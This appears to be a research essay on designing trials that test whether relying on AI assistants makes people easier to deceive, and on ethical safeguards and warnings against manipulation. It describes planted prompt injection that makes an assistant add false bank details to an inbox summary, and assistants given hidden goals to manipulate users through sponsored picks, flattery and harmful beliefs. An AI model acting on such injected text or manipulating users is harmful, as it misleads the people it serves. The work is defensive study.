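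In the proposed trial, the encouraged group would get a free subscription to an AI assistant, an hour's help connecting it to their email, and a weekly suggestion of something to try with it. The other group would get the same amount of attention for something unrelated, such as a note-taking app. People in both groups could choose whether to use an assistant.

People differ greatly in how much they already use AI, so chance could put most of the experienced users in one group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers with experience of trials that measure how AI access changes human performance. To avoid uneven groups, it suggests sorting participants by previous AI experience and randomising within each level.

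An employer that is introducing an assistant in stages could run a cheaper version by randomly choosing which departments get it first. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers such staged releases underused, since companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once. If the company also runs phishing simulations, it already collects part of the data.

### From a difference of 2 points to an effect of 5

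Suppose 70% of the encouraged group use an assistant regularly, compared with 30% of the others. In the test, 13% of the encouraged group and 11% of the others fall for a planted suggestion, so encouragement has raised the rate by 2 percentage points.

That understates the effect of using an assistant, because encouragement changed what only some people did. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) sets out the standard way of classifying participants, by what they would do with and without encouragement. Some would use an assistant either way, some would never use one, and the rest, known as compliers, would use one only if encouraged. Here are invented failure rates that fit the example:

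| | Share of each group | Failure rate if encouraged | Failure rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use an assistant either way | 30% | 14% | 14% |
| Would use one only if encouraged | 40% | 16% | 11% |
| Would not use one either way | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 13% | 11% |

Encouragement makes no difference to people whose behaviour it doesn't change, so they contribute equally to both totals. The whole 2-point gap must come from the 40% who are compliers. Their own effect is therefore:

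(0.13 − 0.11) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05

Using an assistant raised the chance of being deceived by 5 percentage points among the compliers, the people who used one because they were encouraged to. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the local average treatment effect. "Local" means it applies to the compliers and not necessarily to anyone else.

The researchers couldn't observe the middle rows of the table, because they can't tell which of the encouraged users would have used an assistant anyway. To estimate the effect, they need only the overall failure rate and the rate of use in each group. If they compared users with non-users inside the encouraged group, they would find that 15% of users and 8% of non-users failed, and would estimate the effect at 7 percentage points. But part of that gap exists because people who avoid assistants were already harder to fool.

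Dividing by 0.40 also widens the confidence interval. With 4,140 people in each group, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 3.4 points for the 2-point difference and about 1.5 to 8.5 points for the 5-point effect.

### What the estimate assumes

The division is valid only if getting people to use an assistant is the sole way encouragement affects their chances of being deceived. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) reports that researchers doubted the matching assumption in the flu study because the letters might have affected hospital visits directly. For example, a doctor who has just read about flu season might also tell patients to avoid sick relatives.

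Weekly messages about an assistant could have a similar side effect. Some of the phishing trials suggest that just reminding people of the threat makes them more careful, so the messages should never mention fraud, mistakes or checking. If the messages still made people more alert and prevented failures in 1% of the encouraged group, the true effect of using an assistant would be 3 points across the group instead of the measured 2, and 7.5 points among compliers instead of 5. Each point of side effect changes the estimate for compliers by 2.5 points.

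The researchers could look for this problem by testing a random tenth of the participants in the first week, before they have come to rely much on the assistant. Any gap between the groups at that stage would come mainly from the encouragement. But with about 400 people on each side, this check would reliably detect only gaps of around six points or more. Giving the other group equally frequent messages about the note-taking app is a better safeguard.

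Encouragement must also not put off people who would otherwise have tried an assistant, as a month of suggestions might. A few such people would distort the estimate only slightly, but many would make it hard to interpret. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, ruled out this problem by giving only a random group access to the assistant. That is possible with a company's own tool but not with products that anyone can open in a browser.

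Treating use as yes-or-no causes another problem, because encouragement might lead existing users to use the assistant twice as much. Some of the 2 points would then come from them, but dividing by 0.40 would attribute all of the effect to the compliers. The Alibaba study measured use as the share of an employee's chats each day in which they used the assistant. Researchers could similarly record what share of a person's emails or purchases goes through the assistant, and estimate the effect of raising that share.

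Even a good measure of how much people use an assistant doesn't measure how much they rely on it, because some people check everything it tells them. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant and then answered questions about it alone. People who had used AI did no worse on these questions than people who hadn't. Among those with the assistant, heavy users did substantially better alone only if they had also put sustained effort into the problem. People chose their own level of effort, so this doesn't prove that effort made the difference. The finding is still a good reason to record how often participants open a source before acting, as well as how often they consult the assistant.

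### A test for each route of deception

The trial needs separate outcomes for deception by the assistant, through it and without it, because the results could point in different directions.

To test for deception by the assistant, participants would use study money to buy a product that meets a list of requirements. The test assistant would recommend an expensive option from a made-up sponsor, although a cheaper one fits the list better. Anyone who buys the expensive option without opening the product pages fails the test.

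To test deception through the assistant, participants would ask it to summarize an invented company's inbox. One email would contain planted text that makes the assistant include a false request in the summary, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. Opening the email would show that the supplier had not requested the change. Participants would fail if they entered the new details on the dummy form without opening the email.

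In the remaining test, participants would work through an inbox alone, with the assistant switched off. They would find a message about an unpaid delivery fee, which they could pay with a dummy card. The researchers would need to control the inbox so that no AI agent could deal with the message first.

If the encouraged group did worse only on the tests with the assistant, they would seem to have become too trusting of assistants. Doing worse on the delivery message would suggest that they had become less vigilant in general. The group might also do better on all three tests, perhaps because they had seen an assistant make mistakes.

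Each test would include genuine items that look as unusual as the manipulative ones, such as a supplier that really has changed banks or an expensive product that really is the best choice. Refusing or flagging these would count as a false alarm. As in tests with phishing emails, this would let researchers distinguish skill at detecting manipulation from general caution.

Participants would face several lures of each kind, in random order. The researchers would rate each lure's difficulty by trying it on people outside the trial. A lure that almost everybody or almost nobody falls for can't show a difference between the groups. That rules out most of the attacks used by Li and colleagues, because participants seldom noticed them.

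### How other fields plant errors

Researchers who plant mistakes in an AI's work have already solved some of the practical problems. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people examine an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The researchers told GPT-4o what type of error to put in each plan and checked the results by hand. They chose errors that an AI could plausibly make, such as misreading the requirements. Every participant then saw the same plan and draft for a given task. The proposed trial should also fix its planted suggestions in advance, because an assistant that writes a fresh answer each time might be more persuasive with one group than with the other. However, different tasks in the study contained different types of error, so the effect of a hard task could not be separated from the effect of a subtle error.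 Using every type of error in every task would avoid this.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, deliberately wrong advice sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

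But a real assistant that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users. Many airports test their security officers with a much lower rate of planted threats. They use threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. The trial could aim for a similar rate, with two planted suggestions among about 60 answers from the assistant.

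Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure one officer's ability. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, not from luck. It depends on the number of test items:

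R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single item, k is the number of items and R is the reliability of the whole test. At the airport, it took about 100 images per officer to reach an R of 0.7, which the researchers consider enough for comparing groups or forming a first impression of one person. Decisions with consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8.

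If 100 items give a reliability of 0.7, a single item has a reliability of about 0.02, and six items give about 0.12. So if planted suggestions were only as reliable as planted knives, nearly nine tenths of the variation in participants' scores on six suggestions would be due to luck. The trial could still compare groups of thousands of people, because luck averages out at that size. But neither the trial nor an employer using the same method could identify which individuals are gullible.

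The planted images that airports use to test security officers can look artificial, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* when they asked officers to rate them. An officer who spots an artificial-looking knife has recognised the test and might still miss a real one. To avoid this problem, a separate group of people should try to tell the planted suggestions from the assistant's ordinary mistakes before the trial starts. If they can, the suggestions need rewriting.

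Officers at the airport studied by Buser and colleagues got better at finding planted images over the four years. They may have become more skilled or started to recognise images they had seen before, and the data can't show which. The trial should show each participant a given lure only once.

Participants in the trial should get no feedback until the end, unlike airport officers, whose systems tell them immediately whether they have found a planted image. Jones and colleagues found that feedback changes how much people trust an assistant, so it would alter what the researchers want to measure. A separate, randomly chosen group could get feedback after every item, which would show how quickly people adjust without affecting the main comparison.

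### How many people would it take?

The number of people needed in each group depends on the two failure rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. For rates of 11% and 13%, the formula gives about 4,140 people per group.

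| What the trial has to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| 11% against 13% | About 4,140 per group |
| 11% against 14% | About 1,900 per group |
| 11% against 16% | About 730 per group |
| A 2-point difference between two effects | About 8,300 in each of four groups |

The figure of 730 assumes that everyone in one group used an assistant and nobody in the other did, so the results showed the full 5-point effect. Letting people choose whether to use one makes the trial more than five times as large. If better encouragement widened the gap in use between the groups from 40 points to 60, the same 5-point effect would produce a 3-point difference in their results, and 1,900 people per group would be enough.

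The last row applies to questions such as whether reliance does more harm with a hijacked assistant than with no assistant. Suppose reliance adds 4 points with a hijacked assistant and 2 points with none. If different people take each test, researchers have to estimate both effects and subtract one from the other, and the result has twice the variance of a single effect estimate. Each of the four groups must then be about twice as large, for a total of around 33,000 people. A trial of 8,000 could show whether reliance matters at all, but it would be too small to answer this question.

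These figures assume one attempt per person for each kind of deception. Giving everyone two attempts would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than half, because someone who falls for one attempt is more likely to fall for another. If the correlation between a person's two results were 0.1, the trial would need about 2,280 people per group instead of 4,140.

On the other hand, a 5% significance threshold may be too lenient. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. At that threshold, detecting 11% against 13% would take about 7,000 people per group. Since the trial's three outcomes give it three chances of a false positive, the stricter threshold seems sensible if the researchers can recruit that many people.

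### What could spoil the results

Participants might warn each other, which would shrink the difference between the groups, as it can in workplace phishing trials. Researchers could recruit people who don't know each other and test them on different days with different lures. In a workplace, where colleagues talk, they could encourage whole teams instead of individuals. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (2020) notes that researchers often apply encouragement to entire villages or hospitals. Encouraging whole teams requires more participants because teammates tend to behave alike. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.02 between teammates, each group would need about 5,700 people instead of 4,140.

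Some participants will become suspicious anyway. Excluding them from the results would be a mistake, because the trial partly measures whether people notice that something is wrong.

Participants may also use assistants that the researchers can't see. If many people in the encouraged group switched from their own ChatGPT account to the free subscription, recorded use would rise sharply even though their actual use had barely changed, and the estimated effect would be too small. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest offering an amnesty after a trial, so that people can admit without penalty to having used AI they weren't supposed to. This trial wouldn't prohibit any assistant, but asking participants confidentially at the end which ones they had used would help to correct the figures.

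The assistants will change during the three months. One of the practitioners found that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept. Its name hadn't changed, and the old version was no longer available. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with biology, Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection and 11% of participants used it. The researchers found no significant impact on their results. In the proposed trial, the planted suggestions would stay the same even if the underlying model changed. An update that reached everyone at once wouldn't make the comparison unfair, but the result would apply to an assistant that changed over three months, and a different assistant the following year might have another effect.

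Small stakes are a more serious problem, because people may accept bad advice about study money that they would question if their savings were at risk. Airport security tests raise a similar doubt, because planted images may not predict what officers do with real weapons. Buser and colleagues checked this using about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But officers found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Harmless tests can therefore be good for comparing people and still give the wrong failure rate for real threats.

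The trial could vary the stakes at random, so that a wrong decision costs some participants $2 of their pay and others $50. If reliance had the same effect at both levels, it would be more reasonable to expect that effect with larger sums. If the effect shrank at $50, people might be checking more when they have more to lose. But comparing the two levels means measuring another difference between two effects, so detecting a change of 2 points would again take about 33,000 people.

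Finally, the result applies to people who can be persuaded to use an assistant by a free subscription and some reminders. It leaves out those who already use one for everything, who may be affected most. To study them, researchers could pay heavy users to stop using their assistants for a few weeks. METR's experience suggests that many would refuse, though it expects that shorter experiments and possibly higher pay would get more people to comply. A few weeks might also be too short for lost habits to return. The trial would then find no effect even if years of reliance had made these people easier to deceive.

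## Could such a test be run ethically?

The trial would deceive thousands of people, some of them through the kind of assistant they might ask for medical, financial or marital advice. In a phishing simulation, the risky step happens on a page the tester built, which can discard any password someone enters.

Testers can't fully predict what users will do with an assistant's advice. Suppose a tester makes a woman's everyday assistant recommend the wrong dose of a painkiller, and plans to correct it at the end of the week. She might take that dose the same evening, or repeat the advice to her mother, who never agreed to take part in the test.

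Even a correction that arrives in time may not undo the effect, as Salvi and colleagues found when they revealed which books were sponsored. That matters little when someone is choosing a novel, but it would matter if they were choosing a pension fund or deciding whether to leave a partner.

The test could also damage trust that the assistant deserves. If an assistant is usually right about when to see a doctor, people have good reason to listen to it. Someone who learns that it misled her as a test may ignore its next warning, even if that warning is correct. UC Santa Cruz created a similar problem with its false Ebola alert, but people ask an assistant about many subjects, so the doubt could spread further.

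The proposed trial avoids most of these risks by using study money, an invented company's inbox and a dummy card. The encouragement is harder to make harmless. If relying on an assistant does make people easier to deceive, three months of encouragement will have harmed some participants, who could face real scams before they are debriefed. In the example with 4,140 people per group and a 2-point difference, about 83 more people in the encouraged group would fall for a similar real scam if everyone received one. Companies already urge people to use assistants, so the trial seems to add little to the risks of daily life, but participants should hear about the risk before they agree.

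### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Members award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion.

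According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post and another model ranked them. One of more than 30 accounts then posted the top-ranked reply after a random delay. For some replies, a model first guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

Many of the comments contained lies about who was writing. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release 1,532 of them, and Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of those claimed a personal identity or experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

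The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. The moderators explained in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that they had helped with other studies, but these researchers had not asked first and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

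The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI. According to Ho, they considered earlier studies too artificial. They pointed out that forum members ask for opposing arguments, and said they had checked every comment for harm. They later apologised and decided not to publish their results.

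This defence is partly right, because people who don't know about an experiment do behave more naturally than paid volunteers. But researchers can hide which participants are talking to an AI and still get consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), volunteers agreed to take part and then talked to either a human or an AI without knowing which. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes a compromise on Reddit itself, where researchers identified their accounts as research bots in the profiles but not in each comment. Some members may have missed the label, but anyone who was unsure could check the profile.

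The findings were also too weak to justify much. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, the study had no controls for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, so an unknown number of the users whose minds seemed to change may have been bots.

### What the ethics committee missed

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan for the Reddit study in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers tell participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* confirmed that the researchers did not follow these recommendations. The moderators, quoted by Search Engine Journal, also said the researchers had switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised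 ones without consulting the committee again.

Afterwards the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised a stricter review process. It declined to block publication, arguing that the findings were important and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". It also told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left before the study began. If so, nobody at the university was supervising the experiment its committee had reviewed.

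In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst set out what she would have checked about the Reddit study. Her conditions for going ahead without consent resemble the American ones for waiving it, but she would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school before they study its pupils. She also thinks participants should be able to withdraw their data once they learn what happened. In her view, posing as a trauma therapist probably raised the study above low risk, though she concedes that she might not have predicted it.

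Ethical review is a serious problem for tests of assistants, because a language model writes its replies after the committee has met. If the model is told to be persuasive, the committee can't approve its exact words in advance, as it could with a fixed planted suggestion.

### Tests on people who agreed to take part

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing on older people, whom criminals often target. Working with Reuters journalists, they recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers agreed to a "behavioral study on emails" and received one to three fake messages each. Twelve people (11%) clicked, and they immediately saw a page explaining the study.

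That is the percentage of people, not messages; 12 of the 268 messages succeeded, or 4.5%. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* also cites the security company Proofpoint, whose customers fooled their own employees with 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. The two tests used different messages, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the older volunteers were especially easy to fool.

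Heiding and Lermen suspect that knowing about the study made the volunteers more careful. They couldn't measure this, because everyone had agreed to take part. The reporters had also picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to work, which would have raised the rate.

Using a harmless page mattered for this group. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, and only his bank had stopped the $200 charge.

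Akbulut and colleagues protected their participants differently, by inventing the funds, supplements and campaign groups that their assistant discussed, so nobody could buy a bad supplement on its advice. An internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it. The quiz is useful because participants might otherwise skip the explanation, as many employees do when they close a phishing training page within seconds.

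But participants in the finance and health experiments agreed to try what they believed was a new investment or health platform, which is different from agreeing to let an assistant manipulate them.

### Agreeing to be deceived

Authorised deception closes this gap. Before the study, participants would read something like: "The assistant will sometimes give you advice that we have deliberately made wrong. We will tell you afterwards which advice it was." Shen and colleagues used authorised deception, followed by a full debriefing, in their experiment on assistants with hidden aims.

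*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a milder approach. The consent form included a warning that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy completed a structured correction before leaving. Ordinary chatbots carry similar disclaimers, so the warning probably made the study only slightly less realistic. For the same reason, it gave people little reason to expect that someone might mislead them on purpose.

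A franker warning is likely to make people more careful, which would make a difference between the groups harder to detect. Suppose it halved every failure rate in the proposed trial, from 13% and 11% to 6.5% and 5.5%. The difference between the groups would shrink from 2 points to 1, and the trial would need about 8,840 people per group instead of 4,140. The warning could also bias the comparison. If people who rely heavily on an assistant have more room to become careful, the warning would hide part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

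The three-month wait between consent and the test should weaken this effect. Researchers could also measure the warning's effect beforehand in a smaller study, by giving a random half of the participants the frank form and the other half the milder one, then comparing how many in each group fell for the same planted suggestions. Shen and colleagues could not measure this effect in their experiment because all participants received the same consent form.

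### Who should run it?

| Tester | Access | Conflict of interest | Power over participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Staff, their email and their work assistant | May want to justify buying the assistant | High, through discipline and dismissal |
| AI provider | The model, its users and their conversations | Sells the product it is testing | High, through control of what users see |
| University | Volunteers, and whatever models it can obtain | Striking results help careers | Low with volunteers, higher with its own students |
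| Public institute | Volunteers, and models that companies share | May depend on companies' cooperation | Low with volunteers, though it acts for the state |

Only an AI provider can plant a suggestion in its real product on a large scale, and it could do so without anyone noticing. Facebook did something comparable when it secretly altered thousands of people's news feeds to see how their friends' posts affected their mood. After criticism in 2014, it admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way.

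Providers can do honest research on their own products, and Akbulut and colleagues published unflattering results about Gemini. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has left worse results unpublished. Universities have less to lose from a bad result, although the Zurich experiment shows that researchers without a product to sell can still treat people badly.

A public institute working with a university looks like the best choice to run the test. Britain's AI Security Institute already has a board that reviews such research. That board and an Oxford ethics committee approved *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) went through the same two reviews and a third at MIT. The provider could supply a separate test version of its assistant, and the institute could choose the planted suggestions and publish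 the results.

Employers could still help by introducing an assistant in stages, as long as they never saw individual results.

### What the law allows

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Jaidka and Ahmed summarise it, bans purposefully manipulative AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". A dummy payment form or an overpriced product bought with study money falls far short of that, but false advice about a real patient's medicine might not. The article also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age, so a test on older people would need particular care.

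The Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, but a company that planted errors in its live product could hardly claim that exemption.

Complying with Article 5 doesn't make a test ethical. For example, a company could tell a million users trivial lies without causing anyone significant harm. Data protection law is likely to be a bigger obstacle, because the company would have to record how each person responded. People tell assistants a great deal about their health and political opinions, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organisations to process such information unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

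Guessing such details raises the same issue. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users, though she had not opened a formal investigation. A test with an invented inbox needs no profiles and doesn't expose anyone's private mail, including messages from friends who never joined the study. Employers would find it harder to rely on consent, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse.

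### Could simulated users replace people?

Language models can play the users, which would avoid deceiving anyone. In *From Trust to Compromise*, Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues (2026) built a simulator, PhishSim, in which an AI attacker talks to an AI victim. It counts the victim as compromised only after a step outside the chat, such as submitting a password on a malicious site. This is stricter than counting requests for personal information in the chat.

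Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, had simulated users make eight kinds of decision with an assistant instructed to mislead them. One assistant warned a user that reporting misconduct at work could ruin his career, then suggested a quieter course that would protect his job and let him keep feeding his dog. Simulated users accepted the bad recommendation in 15% of cases with the shortest exchange, and in 36% when the exchange was one turn longer and the assistant could plan.

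These figures can't show whether people also give in as a conversation goes on, because a model playing a user may give in more or less easily than a person would.

The assistant may also behave differently with synthetic participants. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies to synthetic participants when told to manipulate, and in 22.3% when given only a covert goal. Both rates were more than double those with real people. The researchers think this is probably because synthetic participants interact differently. They also note that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would see its replies, so different instructions may explain some of the gap. Either way, the simulation would have greatly overstated how much manipulation real participants encountered.

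Shen and colleagues found a related problem when they asked language models to predict how much real people's beliefs would change. Some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it.

Better models may fix some of this, but a simulated user still has not spent three months relying on an assistant. Researchers can instruct a model to act like someone who has, but they would then be telling it how such a person behaves, which is what the trial is meant to find out.

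Simulated users are more useful for rehearsals, in which researchers can check whether the assistant delivers the planted suggestion exactly as approved and see what else it says over a few thousand conversations. The Zurich committee might have learned from a rehearsal that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist, before it did so with real people.

### Conditions for a defensible test

1. **Participants agree to be deceived and can leave without penalty.** Shen and colleagues' participants had this choice and the Reddit users did not. The consent form should also mention that relying on an assistant may carry risks of its own.
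2. **Every planted suggestion leads somewhere harmless.** Akbulut and colleagues' invented supplements are a good model. Real medicines, savings and relationships are off limits.
3. **An ethics committee approves the exact wording, and its conditions are binding.** In Zurich, researchers could ignore the committee's advice and change their method. Someone outside the team should check what the assistant actually tells people.
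4. **The testers get permission from whoever looks after the group.** On a forum that means the moderators. In a workplace it should include staff representatives as well as managers.
5. **Everyone gets a debriefing, including people who weren't fooled.** A page that appears when someone clicks, like Heiding and Lermen's, is not enough on its own. The debriefing should identify each false statement, check with a quiz that people have understood, and let them withdraw their data.
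6. **No employer or AI provider sees individual results or can block publication.** An employer could use the results against staff, and a provider has a product to protect.
7. **The test can answer its question.** It needs a comparison group, genuine items to measure false alarms, and enough people. The Reddit experiment deceived its participants without adequate controls.

These conditions rule out secretly testing people through the assistants they use every day. A defensible test therefore can't directly measure how often people would follow a false suggestion when their own savings are at stake. Banks and fraud investigators may be able to estimate this rate from real cases, if they start recording whether an assistant was involved.

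## Would warnings or practice attacks protect assistant users?

Researchers could test assistant users with practice attacks, as in simulated phishing, but leave out the training, which made little difference in the large randomised phishing trials. In one of those trials, however, a short warning above each fake email cut clicks by nearly two thirds. Similar warnings seem to help assistant users, at least when the software has accurate information about which replies are manipulative.

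### A watchdog beside the chat

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about replies that look manipulative. The program appears as a cartoon dog next to the chat. The dog barks to warn the user, and the program names the suspected tactic and asks the user a question about the reply.

The 150 American participants planned a week in Paris and then researched a work presentation about social media. The chatbot, built on GPT-4o, gave each person 28 replies, ten of which the researchers had told it to make manipulative. For example, it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories or suggested putting clients' names in the presentation. After each of these replies, participants chose whether to go along with it. They could also flag any reply they considered manipulative.

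The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

| What people got | Went along with manipulative replies | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| A briefing, then writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

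Only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced how often people went along with the chatbot, and nothing significantly increased flagging. People who got these warnings therefore resisted manipulation more, apparently without recognising it more. They may have seen no point in flagging a reply that already had a warning, but they were also no more likely than the control group to report afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative.

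The two groups with warnings did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that having to answer a warning makes it less effective. The briefings may also have worked, since their effect only just missed significance (p = 0.07).

People who accepted a sensible idea after a compliment were also counted as going along with the chatbot, so going along was not always a mistake. A choice between two Paris hotels is better evidence. The chatbot promoted the hotel with the lower rating and higher price, and 15 people (50%) in the control group chose it, compared with 4 (13%) of those who saw dismissable warnings. These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the warnings probably prevented some bad choices.

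False alarms would be a serious problem in everyday use. In the group with dismissable warnings, the dog barked at about 4 of the 18 ordinary replies each person saw and missed about 1 of the 10 manipulative ones, so roughly a third of its warnings were false. If only 1% of an ordinary assistant's replies were manipulative, the same error rates would make about 96% of the warnings false, and users would soon learn to ignore the dog. Participants also made choices after ordinary replies, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether false alarms discouraged them from following good suggestions.

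### Labels from a perfect detector

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with more detailed warnings. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics, such as managing money. The chatbot, adapted from the one in Shen and colleagues' experiment, secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief.

A randomly chosen 238 of them used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels under its replies then showed whether it was applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 people talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

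On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points. The labels may have blocked nearly all of the chatbot's influence, since some of the 3.3-point movement may have happened without it. Participants had chosen from topics on which their first ratings were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again.

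Here people both recognised the manipulation and resisted it. Those with DISARM rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, against 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 against 5.0). Even so, about 40% of their messages contained no pushback. When they objected, they usually disputed the advice and seldom challenged the chatbot's motives.

But DISARM took its labels from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which named its tactic and hidden aim, so it did not have to detect anything. A company or attacker trying to manipulate users would be unlikely to publish such a plan. When Smith and colleagues asked another language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, it agreed with the judgements of two researchers on the team only slightly more often than chance, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows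 what a nearly perfect detector could achieve, but it doesn't measure how often a real one would raise false alarms.

The labels may also have affected what people were willing to admit. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is pushing a harmful idea may not want to report that it persuaded them. A later test of what people did would be more convincing than a rating made straight after the conversation.

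### Warning people in advance

A general warning can be given without first detecting manipulation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed people a short message before they talked to a chatbot about politics. The message said that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans, who discussed housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

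The warning reduced the chatbots' influence by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. The reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots did not move people very far even without the warning. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. That result is useful because a real warning usually can't include this information.

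Warnings about mistakes have been less successful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to inaccurate AI answers. In one study it covers, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), researchers tried to lower people's trust in AI-generated information before they saw any. According to the review, this made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

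Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better because it was about a motive. People who know that a chatbot may be arguing for one side can discount all of its arguments for that side, whereas people who know only that it makes mistakes can't tell which statements to doubt. But the studies also covered different subjects, and political opinions may be easier to protect than beliefs about facts.

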